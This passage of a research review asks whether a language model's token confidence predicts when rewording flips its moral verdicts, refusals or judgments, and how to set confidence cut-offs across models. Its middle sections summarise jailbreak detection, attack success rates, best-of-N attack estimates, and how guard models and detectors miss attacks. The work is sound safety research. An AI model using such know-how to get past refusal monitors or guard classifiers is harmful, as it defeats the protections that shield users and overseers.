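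Signs of doubt in a model's written reasoning were more informative. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model mark where three reasoning models reconsidered or checked their judgment. When a model showed these signs in all three structured task formats, its verdicts agreed across the formats 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never did. This method uses the written reasoning instead of the probabilities, and the result concerns changes in verdict between formats, not between wordings of the post.

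### Opinion questions and light paraphrases

Studies of lighter rewording generally find that large models give fairly consistent value judgments, especially on uncontroversial topics. None of them tests whether a model's confidence on one wording predicts a different judgment on another.

The most relevant measurements come from Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*. They tested models that are now old, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o, on about 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics. For multiple-choice questions, they measured how much the probabilities of the answer options changed between paraphrases. Large models were about as consistent as the 81 people who answered paraphrased questions in the same study. Chat-tuned models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial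 ones, such as euthanasia.

This fits the idea that close calls are less stable, but controversy isn't the same as low confidence, since a model can have a firm view on a topic that divides people. GPT-4 decided which topics were controversial. The consistency measure also differs from a flip rate because it counts a change in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.60 as inconsistency, even though the answer stays the same.

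*Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested five models on 200 opinion questions, each with five paraphrases, at temperature 0. The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither". For the three most consistent models, about 90% of the answers to paraphrases matched the most common answer for that question. The share of questions with inconsistent answers is higher than the remaining 10%. It is half if each affected question has one odd answer out of five, but could be as low as 17% if the odd answers cluster in fewer questions.

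Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) between answers to the original questions and answers to their paraphrases was 0.67 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 0.31 for Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, although both also had high raw consistency. A model can have high raw consistency and low kappa if it gives the same answer to nearly every question, because its answers would then often match by chance.

Some of these flips may be reasonable, because only one person checked the paraphrases and some may differ in meaning from the original questions. For example, one question asks whether higher education should be free for students, and its paraphrase asks whether it would be fair to make university "accessible without financial burden". Someone who supports grants for poor students but not free tuition could consistently answer no to the first and yes to the second.

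Newer models may be more stable, but the evidence is limited. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models on ten pairs of paraphrased dilemmas, with and without extended reasoning. Every model gave the same verdict to both wordings in at least nine of the ten pairs. Madur concludes that these models are robust to paraphrase, but the uncertainty intervals extend about 20 percentage points either way. A model that flipped on 20% of all such pairs would still have a 38% chance of flipping on at most one of ten. Claude and DeepSeek each went from ten consistent pairs to nine with reasoning turned on, a change far too small to show that reasoning made them less consistent.

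Two other recent studies found little effect from light paraphrase. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reworded the phrases that describe values in clinical dilemmas, such as a patient's preference for one treatment. On average, fewer than 9% of decisions changed at any level of rewording, compared with 3% on a rerun, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reversing the values changed far more decisions, as it should. The study excluded cases in which reruns of the original were tied, which are among the most likely to flip.

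*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave models choices such as whether to move a dog or a watercolor painting out of the rain first. Paraphrasing 262 prompts did not reliably change how often four models put the living subject first. But this overall rate would stay the same if equal numbers of answers flipped in each direction.

### Is a flip on a balanced dilemma an error?

If the reasons on both sides are about equal, either verdict may be defensible. A thoughtful person could blame the narrator one day and no one the next without making an obvious mistake. People also disagree most about such cases. In a study of 1,618 real dilemmas, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) found that models matched human judgments only where people largely agreed. On this view, a screen that flags balanced dilemmas is finding hard questions rather than faulty answers. Moore and colleagues leave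 open whether inconsistency on value questions is good or bad.

A true paraphrase gives a model no reason to change its verdict. Two verdicts may both be acceptable, but the choice between them shouldn't depend on a synonym. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) compare a model whose moral verdict depends on irrelevant features to one that adds 3 and 1 correctly but gets 1 plus 3 wrong. They argue that such inconsistency reveals faulty reasoning even when nobody knows the right verdict.

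Tennant and colleagues tested whether the order of arguments affects models' recommendations, using 200 dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree. Four models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, discussed each dilemma with a simulated user who raised one argument for an action and one against it. When the order of the arguments changed, the recommendation reversed in 13% to 22% of cases. Models tended to favor the last argument, but only when the two arguments came in separate messages. The researchers ran each conversation with a single random seed, so they can't say how many recommendations would have reversed on a rerun with the same order.

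The arithmetic comparison goes too far for evenly balanced cases, where neither of two opposite verdicts has to be wrong. If rewording such a case flips the verdict, something other than the reasons broke the tie. That would be fairly harmless if the model said that the case was close, but models seldom do. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people choosing between two patients often declined to decide, while language models very rarely expressed indecision. A firm verdict that another wording would have reversed misleads the user about how close the case is. It can also be unfair, because two people with the same quarrel may get different verdicts just because one of them tells the story better.

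The direction of the flips helps show whether they come from balanced dilemmas or from bias. If a dilemma is balanced and the new wording adds nothing, verdicts should flip in each direction about equally often. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found roughly this for surface edits. But when the task format changed, 1,715 flips across all formats cleared a narrator whom the model had blamed, and only 395 went the other way. Balanced dilemmas alone can't explain this imbalance. The format pushed the verdicts in one direction, and a user who saw only one format couldn't notice this.

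## Does confidence predict which requests can be jailbroken?

No published study appears to have measured single-pass confidence on plain harmful requests and then checked which of those requests could be jailbroken. Existing studies mostly use a model's probabilities to detect whether an incoming prompt is an attack, or to monitor when the refusal fails as the model answers one. Forecasting would use the probabilities on the plain request to predict whether some other wording would succeed.

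A confidence score can detect attacked prompts very well and still be no help in predicting which plain requests can be jailbroken. Suppose a model refuses ten plain harmful requests with a probability of 0.99 each, and answers attacked versions of all ten with a first-token probability of 0.60. Flagging every prompt that scores below 0.80 catches all ten attacks. But the model was equally confident on all ten plain requests, so those scores could not have been used to predict which were at risk.

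### Detecting attacks from the model's output

*Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026) scores the first ten tokens of each response. The score, TokenSAR, is an average of the tokens' negative log-probabilities, weighted by how much removing each token would change the sentence's meaning. The paper calls it entropy, but it uses only the probability of each token the model wrote, so it is closer to length-normalised likelihood. A score of 0.15 corresponds to an average token probability of about 0.86, and a score of 0.44 to about 0.64.

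The table gives typical scores (the mean of the middle half) for 50 prompts of each type:

| Model | Harmless | Plain harmful | Attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 100% |
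| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 96% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% |

Six of the eight models were clearly less certain when responding to attacks. Falcon3 refused every attack, so its low uncertainty score probably just reflects a stock refusal. The method did fail on Vicuna, where nearly all attacks succeeded but uncertainty scores were no higher than usual. Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weak safety training.

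The cut-off is the 75th percentile of scores on harmless prompts, so it flags a quarter of harmless prompts by design. On Llama 3 8B, it caught every successful attack, with about 19 false alarms among the 100 other prompts. A guard model, a separate classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, caught only half of the attacks using the same ten tokens.

The harmless prompts were ordinary questions, while the attacks had unusual formatting, so TokenSAR may partly detect strange prompts rather than refusals that fail. The success rates are also uncertain because they come from a search for refusal phrases. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), one family of attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time according to keyword matching but only 2.7% according to a language model that graded the answers.

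Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, tested a simpler single-pass score, the probability of the first output token. The AUROC for detecting one automated attack by low confidence was 0.89 on both Llama 2 models, but 0.17 on Vicuna 7B and 0.05 on Vicuna 13B. Both Vicuna models were almost always more confident on attacks than on harmless prompts, so screening for low confidence would have let nearly all of the attacks through.

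Adding a short instruction before the prompt and dividing the logits by a temperature raised the two Vicuna figures to 0.80 and 0.94. Temperature can change how prompts rank by confidence only when there are more than two options. Chen and colleagues compare a prompt with logits of 10, 9 and 1 to one with logits of 10, 8 and 8. At temperature 1, the top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79, so confidence is higher on the second prompt. At temperature 2, they are 0.62 and 0.58, so confidence is higher on the first.

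*Furina*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that heavier rewording of harmful requests makes a model's output more uncertain and weakens its internal safety signals.

### Entropy across the prompt

Entropy can also be measured on the prompt, before the model writes anything. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci et al., 2026) uses the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at a middle layer into a provisional next-token distribution. This gives an entropy for every position in the prompt from a single pass. The paper compares the average entropy with its trend, measured as the share of steps on which entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts (down for Llama and Qwen, up for Gemma).

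The table shows how well each score separated harmful from harmless prompts, averaged over six pairs of datasets. The middle layer is about 69% of the way through the network.

| AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend, middle layer | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Average entropy, middle layer | 0.663 | 0.861 | 0.657 |
| Average entropy, last layer probed | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.638 |
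| Trend, middle layer, against look-alike harmless prompts | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that average entropy carries little signal and that the trend carries much more. This is true of the middle layer in Llama and Gemma. At the end of the network, where the model's actual token probabilities come from, average entropy did nearly as well as the trend on two of the three models. (These last-layer figures may be slightly generous, because the layer-by-layer results seem to count separation in either direction.)

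The findings don't conflict with those of Rubenbauer and colleagues, because entropy across the prompt reflects how predictable the user's text is, while TokenSAR reflects the model's confidence in its own response. The studies also use different prompts. Nikolenko and colleagues set out to study jailbreaks, but their harmful prompts are mostly plain requests, which had similar TokenSAR scores to harmless ones.

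Nikolenko and colleagues' method probably detects topic and style more than danger. It had an AUROC below 0.5 when distinguishing harmful prompts from similar but harmless ones, such as a question about disposing of hazardous medical waste. The harmless prompts showed the trend that the method treats as a sign of harm more strongly than the harmful prompts did. The researchers did not check whether the models answered any of the requests, and their Llama and Gemma models were base versions, not trained to refuse.

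### Following a failure as the answer unfolds

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tracked the balance between complying and refusing throughout each answer. Their method, Temporal Logit Observability, uses one list of words typical of compliance and another typical of refusal. At each token, it averages the ten highest logits from each list and subtracts the refusal average from the compliance average. A positive score means the model leans toward complying.

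They ran three kinds of attack on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 60 harmful requests for each of the 12 combinations. A guard model then labelled the answers as safe or unsafe. The table shows how well different readings of the score separated successful from failed attacks:

| Reading | AUROC, all 720 answers pooled | Average AUROC within the 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first token | 0.680 | 0.705 |
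| Average over the first five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| Time until the score first favors refusal | 0.784 | 0.679 |
| Average over the whole answer | 0.758 | 0.750 |

Within a combination, using the first five tokens instead of the first step alone barely improved prediction, and using the whole answer improved it slightly. The five-token score does much better in the pooled figures, but a score can also do well there by separating combinations where attacks usually work from those where they rarely do. The accuracy of the first-step score also varied widely. Under the same attack, it was close to guessing on Qwen (0.51) and very accurate on Llama (0.94), although only five attacks on Llama succeeded.

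The score before the first token can still be misleading. In 40.0% of failed attacks, it favored complying, but the average score over the answer favored refusing. This happened in only 7.7% of successful attacks. For one harmful question put to Mistral in two attack formats, the score turned toward refusal at the 5th token in the failed attack but only at the 42nd in the successful one. *HARC* (2026) describes a similar pattern inside models, where signals of refusal return during some successful jailbreaks but too late to change the answer.

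Some of these apparent reversals may come from how Park and colleagues compute the score. They average ten logits instead of adding up the probabilities of all refusal openings, which can hide a firm refusal. Suppose one refusal token has a logit of 10 and nine others have 0, while ten compliance tokens have 2 each. The averages are 1 and 2, so the score favors complying, although the refusal tokens together have a probability above 0.99. A true decision margin might show that the model was going to refuse from the start.

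Park and colleagues also tested a rule that stops an answer if the score hasn't favored refusal within five tokens. This lowered the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that end in an unsafe answer, from 39.6% to 13.1%. The rule stopped none of the plain harmless requests, but it stopped 46.0% of harmless requests written in an attack's format. The lack of false alarms on plain requests is surprising, because there is no obvious reason for the score to favor refusal during ordinary helpful answers either. It suggests the score depends partly on formatting, as Park and colleagues acknowledge for harmless prompts.

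### Forecasting from the plain request

Detection and monitoring require the attack itself, but forecasting uses only the plain request to predict the effect of rewording it. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as "a failure of invariance", because the harmful intent stays the same while the new wording moves the model away from refusing. So confidence could in principle help forecast jailbreaks for the same reason it helps predict other flips, since a smaller change is enough to reverse a refusal when the model was already close to complying.

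The results on TokenSAR suggest that confident refusals provide little protection against jailbreaks. Llama 2 7B refused all 50 plain harmful requests, and its responses had an average token probability of about 0.99. Yet 94% of the attacks on it succeeded, at least by keyword matching. On Llama 3 8B every attack succeeded, so no score could have separated vulnerable requests from safe ones. These token probabilities include the stock wording of the refusal, so they don't directly measure the margin between refusing and complying.

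*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, shows a similar pattern across broad categories of harm. The rate of unsafe answers to plain requests ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content, a spread of almost 19 percentage points. Under attack, the rates ranged from 14.78% to 22.66%, a spread of about 8 points. Categories that models reliably refused in plain form were therefore much less protected under attack than their original rates would suggest. This comparison uses refusal rates, not confidence, and individual requests may differ more than categories do.

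The closest work to predicting whether an individual request can be jailbroken uses the model's hidden state instead of its token probabilities. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly 100 harmful requests, with no attack added, activated the refusal direction in four models. The refusal direction is a pattern in the hidden state associated with refusing. Activation by itself predicted which requests could be jailbroken in only one of the models, Vicuna 13B. When the analysis also accounted for how the attack changed the hidden state, stronger activation was associated with fewer successful attacks in three of the four models.

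On every model except Vicuna, how far the activations shifted away from refusal mattered more than where they started. This fits the margin model, since the plain request shows only the original margin, not the shift. Some requests still failed much more consistently than others across attacks, so part of this variation should be predictable. The refusal direction captures little of it. When Ball and colleagues compared different wordings of the requests on two models, changes in activation correlated only weakly with changes in attack success (−0.08 and −0.18).

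*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that two models may both refuse the same prompt even though one gives a much higher probability to continuations that become harmful. The paper's estimate of this probability correlated with the share of harmful answers among 100 sampled responses. However, the paper estimated it for requests already in an attack template, so the estimate measures the risk of a particular wording and doesn't predict the effect of rephrasing.

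### Forecasting which models are vulnerable

Forecasts for whole models work much better. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, collected responses from 82 models and used 79 of the models for prediction. They gave each model the same small set of prompts, converted the responses into embeddings, and mapped the models so that those with similar responses were close together. They then estimated a new model's attack success rate by comparing its position with those of models whose rates were known. They got the best results by combining this estimate with the share of attacks that succeeded in the small set.

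Helm and colleagues tested how well the combined method identified the most vulnerable quarter of models. They used the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for guessing here. The method scored 0.84 with 10 prompts and 0.94 with 50, while a full evaluation uses 2,622. Harmless prompts were about as useful as a typical category of harmful ones, which suggests that the map captures a model's general style of responding.

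This method uses the text of the responses, not token probabilities, and it can't identify which requests a model will fail on. Two models with an attack success rate of 30% may fail on completely different requests. Vulnerability also depends on how a model is deployed. Under 100 different system prompts, the attack success rate of one small Gemma model ranged from 22% to 80%. Confidence measured without the system prompt used in practice could therefore predict even plain refusals poorly.

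### Why an attacker's search makes forecasting harder

A forecast based on ordinary paraphrases describes typical shifts, but an attacker needs only one wording that works. The margin model shows how much this matters. With a spread of 1.5 logits and independent rewordings, the chance that at least one rewording breaks a refusal is:

| Probability of refusing | 1 rewording | 100 rewordings | 10,000 rewordings |
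|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.5% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 10% | almost 100% |
| 0.999 | 0.0002% | 0.02% | 2% |

Confidence still ranks the three requests correctly, but a refusal that looks safe against one rewording may be almost certain to fail against thousands. The cut-off for an acceptable refusal therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker can make.

Real shifts may also include rare, very large ones that hardly affect the average. Suppose two refusals each have a margin of 3 logits. Rewording never moves the first margin by more than half a logit. For the second, one rewording in 1,000 lowers the margin by 10 logits and the rest leave it unchanged. The average shift is close to zero for both, and five test paraphrases would almost certainly flip neither. After 1,000 rewordings, the first refusal still holds, but the second has a 63% chance of having failed.

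A deliberate search is a greater threat than random attempts because it looks for wordings that move the margin in a particular direction. The difference can be large, as the trained vectors described earlier flipped far more logical judgments than random vectors of the same size. An attack may also add a shared push toward complying.

Repeating a harmful request without rewording it can be enough to get an unsafe answer from a model that initially refused. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each plain harmful request at a temperature of 0.8. According to the stricter of two evaluators, half of the requests got at least one unsafe answer. Single-pass confidence might help predict which requests these are, since the wording stays the same, but only if it captures decisions the model makes after the first token.

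*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a few attempts per request to estimate what many attempts would achieve. It treats the chance of success per attempt as varying between requests according to a beta distribution with parameters *α* and *β*. The expected share of requests that fail at least once in *N* attempts is then

1 − B(*α*, *β* + *N*) / B(*α*, *β*)

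where B is the beta function. With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 20, for example, the average chance per attempt is 2.4%, and 59% of requests fail within 100 attempts. If every request had the same 2.4% chance, 92% would fail. The gap shows how much requests can differ, and so how useful a good forecast for individual requests would be. This method gets its information from repeated attempts, though, not from a single pass.

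Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how likely a harmful output is for the riskiest prompt in a large set. For each of 100 to 1,000 prompts seeking dangerous chemical or biological information, they measured the probability *p* of a harmful output. In most tests, this was the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes a single pass to compute. They converted *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and assumed that among the riskiest prompts this score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. If the riskiest prompt in 100 had a probability of 0.0001 and the riskiest in 1,000 had 0.001, the line would predict about 0.02 for the riskiest in 100,000.

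Forecasts for up to 90,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for forecasts based on average behavior. They also underestimated the highest risk less often (34% of the time versus 72%), which matters more for safety. Jones and colleagues estimate how dangerous the worst prompt will be, but not which request it will concern. Their simulated attackers did not learn from failed attempts, so an attacker who does would probably succeed sooner than forecast.

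## Can one confidence threshold serve different models?

One confidence threshold probably can't serve different models without an adjustment for each. Even if a confidence score ranks prompts by flip risk equally well on two models, a threshold that works on one may flag far too many or too few prompts on the other. Sadanandan and Behzadan repeated their X-ray test on a second model and showed that the ranking carried over, but they did not apply the first model's threshold to the second. No published study appears to have done this for flips. The available evidence comes from guard models and from moving thresholds between datasets, languages and scores.

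### Why a good ranking doesn't fix the cut-off

Suppose that model B's logits are half as large as model A's, and that rewording also moves B's margins half as far. The same prompt then looks like this on the two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Decision margin | 2.94 | 1.47 |
| Spread of shifts from rewording | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Chance that one rewording flips the decision | 2.5% | 2.5% |
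| Probability of the chosen decision | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Token entropy | 0.20 nats | 0.48 nats |

The decision is equally stable on both models, but a cut-off of 0.3 nats passes the prompt on A and flags it on B. That cut-off corresponds to a margin of about 2.33, at which one rewording flips the decision 6% of the time on A but only 0.1% on B. Accepting the same 6% risk on B would require a cut-off of 0.55 nats.

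AUROC can't reveal this problem, because halving every margin doesn't change it.

A cut-off can also fail when two models' scores look alike. If model C has the same margins as A but a spread of 3, the prompt has an entropy of 0.20 nats on both, but one rewording flips C's behavior 16% of the time. C's single-pass scores would not show this, so someone has to reword some prompts and check how often the behavior changes.

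Real models seem to need different cut-offs. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses token entropy to help decide whether a model should reason step by step. The method adds up the entropy of the first 64 tokens and compares the total with a cut-off tuned for each model. Across seven models, the cut-offs ranged from 10 to 39, or about 0.16 to 0.61 per token, and three models shared a cut-off of 32. These cut-offs were used to save computation, not to find flips. They also may not be very precise, because removing the entropy condition barely changed accuracy on the four models tested without it.

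Training can change what a score means even within one model. MedGemma's calibration error on PadChest was 15.9% before fine-tuning, 11.1% after Sadanandan and Behzadan trained an adapter in five layers, and 26.9% after they trained one in all 34. These figures are a good reason to recheck the cut-off after any update, though they don't show how the link between entropy and flips changed. Preference training and reasoning training may also change that link, since both reward some responses over others and so can concentrate probability on them. If entropy fell and flips did not, the old cut-off would pass too many unstable prompts.

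### Moving a cut-off to new data

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested a cut-off in their X-ray study, but the test was an easy one. They chose the cut-off on a random half of PadChest and applied it to the other half, repeating this for 1,000 random splits. Among the answers that passed, 0.6% were wrong and 1.6% flipped. But only 21% passed, or about 90 answers in each half, so these rates amount to an average of less than one wrong answer and one or two flips per split. Both halves also came from the same collection and the same model. The result therefore shows that the cut-off didn't depend on the quirks of one random sample, but not that it would work at another hospital. They advise recalibrating it at each site.

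Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the data do change in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*. They used 19 uncertainty scores to catch wrong answers rather than flips. For each score, they chose cut-offs on 500 questions to catch a given share of the wrong answers, then measured the share caught on 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA. The table gives the average gap between the intended and actual shares, in percentage points, over all targets from 0% to 100%. The column headings show where the cut-offs came from.

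| Score | Llama 3 8B: TriviaQA | Other factual questions | Math problems | GPT-4o mini: TriviaQA | Other factual questions | Math problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised likelihood | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| MARS | 3.5 | 2.5 | 7.7 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| P(True) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 | 12.3 | 16.3 | 20.0 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 | 8.4 | 13.1 | 14.2 |

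The first two scores use the token probabilities of a single answer. MARS gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for answering the question. Semantic entropy needs several sampled answers.

On Llama 3, a likelihood cut-off from another dataset missed its target by 9 to 10 points on average. A screen meant to catch 80% of wrong answers might catch only 70%, or might catch 90% but raise more false alarms. On GPT-4o mini, taking the cut-off for the same score from another dataset did not make the miss any larger. So a cut-off can work on new data for one model but not for another. Bakman and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each model, so they did not test whether one could work for both.

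A change of language can also make a cut-off unreliable, because confidence may not fall as far as accuracy does. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), moving from English to other languages lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on average but confidence by only 1.8. The lowest cut-off that gave each model 95% accuracy in English did not maintain that accuracy in other languages. Setting a new cut-off for each language could restore it, but coverage fell from 85% in English to 73% overall and 60% in Tamil.

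The most favorable result comes from Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. They scored individual claims and sentences in long answers by Llama 4 Maverick, mostly by checking them against other sampled answers, so this is evidence about repeated sampling, not a single pass. They chose cut-offs on a set of biographies and applied them to a set of science and geography questions, and vice versa. They measured F1, which combines the share of accepted statements that are correct with the share of correct statements that are accepted. Using the other dataset's cut-off lowered F1 by at most 0.028 for claims and 0.049 for sentences.

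Bouchard and colleagues conclude that cut-offs can be applied to new subjects with little loss, but some of these cut-offs probably accepted nearly every claim. Such a cut-off would transfer almost perfectly but be useless for screening. About 73% of the model's claims about science and geography were correct, so accepting every claim would have given an F1 of about 0.85. The tuned cut-offs reached 0.84.

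Moving a cut-off from one score to another worked much worse. On the biographies, using a cut-off tuned for a text-similarity score lowered F1 from 0.63 to 0.40 for one sentence score and from 0.60 to 0.31 for another. This is the rescaling problem again, because two scores can both run from 0 to 1 and still spread the same sentences very differently over that range. A cut-off tuned for token entropy shouldn't be expected to work for stated confidence or sampling entropy, even on the same model.

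### Guard models

A guard model scores how harmful a text appears, then blocks or allows it by comparing the score with a cut-off, usually the default one. This score differs from the main model's confidence in its own decision, but choosing a cut-off poses the same problem for both.

*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi) tested five guards from different vendors, including Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service, on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts. At their default cut-offs, the guards rejected between 5% and 92% of the harmless paraphrases. A company that switched guards and kept the vendor's settings could therefore see a very large change in false alarms.

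Punjabi also used a permutation test to check whether the guards treat a prompt and its paraphrases alike. If they do, the original's score should be equally likely to hold any rank in the group. With nine paraphrases, for example, the original should have the highest score 10% of the time. The original's rank gives a p-value, and over many prompts these p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the five guards, the largest gap between the observed distribution and an even spread was 0.13 to 0.28. With 150 prompts, chance alone would rarely produce a gap above about 0.11.

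The choice of prompts may explain some of the change in the guards' scores. The prompts came from collections of harmless requests that look harmful. A paraphrase may drop the alarming word that got the original into the collection, in which case a lower score is reasonable. The test treats originals and paraphrases as interchangeable, which may not hold for prompts selected this way.

Punjabi then used a conformal method to set a separate threshold for each prompt from its paraphrases. False alarms fell to between 11% and 23%, but the share of harmful requests detected also fell, from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the five guards detected only 10% to 14%, which is no higher than their false-alarm rates. The method itself may explain this, because a harmful request's paraphrases are harmful too, and if a guard scores them all equally high, the original doesn't stand out.

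Reasoning before a verdict also changes a guard's scores. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B as a safety classifier and compared its verdicts with and without written reasoning. In both cases, the score was the probability of the token "unsafe" at the verdict. With reasoning, accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5 rose from 76.9% to 80.6%. But with thresholds set to flag only 1% of safe texts, the classifier caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without.

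This is because reasoning pushed scores toward 0 and 1, including for texts the model misjudged. In one example, the model gave a harmless request for a video script about making money with AI tools a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% at the end. A cut-off high enough to let such texts through also lets through most of the harmful ones. Scores rose similarly on average among falsely flagged texts, although this is partly a selection effect, since a text counts as falsely flagged only if its final score is high.

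Training explains much of the gap in this model. Before it was fine-tuned on a safety dataset that included worked reasoning, Llama 3 8B caught 29.5% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 31.8% without, at the same 1% false-alarm rate. Fine-tuning lowered the rate with reasoning and raised the rate without it. But QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that the researchers did not fine-tune, also caught fewer unsafe texts with reasoning (16.8%) than without (30.6%).

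Chegini and colleagues chose the best cut-off for each mode separately, so recalibration can't recover this loss. The scores for errors and correct verdicts had become too similar at the top of the scale. A screen for flips could have the same problem if it used the decision margin after a long chain of reasoning, where stable and unstable decisions may both have a probability close to 1.

### Temperature scaling

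Temperature scaling could solve the problem in the example with models A and B. Dividing B's logits by 0.5 would double them, so the same cut-off would work for both models.

This works only if the temperature that makes confidence match accuracy also makes flip rates match across models. Models A and C could both be perfectly calibrated for correctness, and a prompt at 0.95 confidence would still flip 2.5% of the time on A and 16% on C. Fitting the temperature also requires questions with known answers, which moral dilemmas don't have. To screen for flips, it would make more sense to divide each model's margins by the typical shift that rewording causes on that model. The prompt in the example would then score 1.96 on both A and B, and 0.98 on C. Measuring those shifts requires paraphrases and access to logits, but not known answers.

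Temperature scaling had uneven results even when used to calibrate confidence to accuracy. In the X-ray study, it cut the calibration error on PadChest by about two-thirds, but on MIMIC the error fell only from 10.9% to 9.6%. There were just 29 MIMIC questions for fitting the temperature, compared with 129 from PadChest, which may explain the difference. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, fitting a temperature for each language on 500 labeled items lowered the calibration error from 4.1% to 2.9%.

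### Percentile cut-offs

Another approach is to flag the same share of prompts on every model, for example the least certain 20%. This needs only an unlabeled sample of typical prompts. It also solves the problem with A and B, whose least certain prompts are the same.

Xia, Wang and colleagues tried a related method, which sets the cut-off from a model's average entropy on several datasets without using correct answers. Accuracy on all seven models stayed within one percentage point of the results with tuned cut-offs. The comparison favors the method, though, because it could use the correct answer to choose between two candidate answers.

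Withholding the same share of answers from different models can leave very different flip rates among the rest. Withholding the least certain 20% of the fine-tuned MedGemma's answers left a flip rate of 5.7%. The original model flipped on 74% of the questions, so withholding 20% of its answers would have left a rate of about 68% even if every withheld answer had been one that flipped.

The prompts used to set a threshold also have to resemble real use. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreak detectors on four models, setting each threshold so that 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection would trigger the detector. Most of the detectors use a model's hidden states or gradients, not its confidence. On harmless prompts from real users, one of these detectors had a false-alarm rate of 12% to 27%, depending on the model. A simpler detector, which measures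 how improbable the prompt's words are according to the model, had a rate of 12% to 17%.

Choosing the cut-off on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but many attacks then got through. On Llama 2, the first detector's average detection rate over 12 kinds of attack fell from 97% to 57%. For one attack, which adds a string of text to the end of a harmful request, the detector had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 11% of cases. Nearly all of the missed cases scored just below the cut-off, and raising the false-alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6% would have caught every one. The detection rate for the same attack was 0.2% on Llama 3 and 100% on Mistral, although each model had its own percentile cut-off. Protection can therefore vary widely even with a high AUROC and a fixed false-alarm rate.

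### A small labeled set for each model

The most direct remedy is to measure each model's flip rate and choose its cut-off from that. A small sample may be enough. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* targeted 95% accuracy, and cut-offs chosen on 50 labeled items gave 93.7% on new items, compared with 94.7% for 200 labeled items and 94.9% for 500. Labeling items for flips requires running paraphrases instead of using an answer key.

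A small sample can look good by luck. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, guard against this with an upper confidence bound on the error rate among the answers that pass. They apply it to multiple-choice questions, with the token probability of the chosen option as the confidence score, but the same calculation works for flips. If *n* prompts pass the cut-off and none of them flips, the bound is

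1 − *δ*^(1/*n*)

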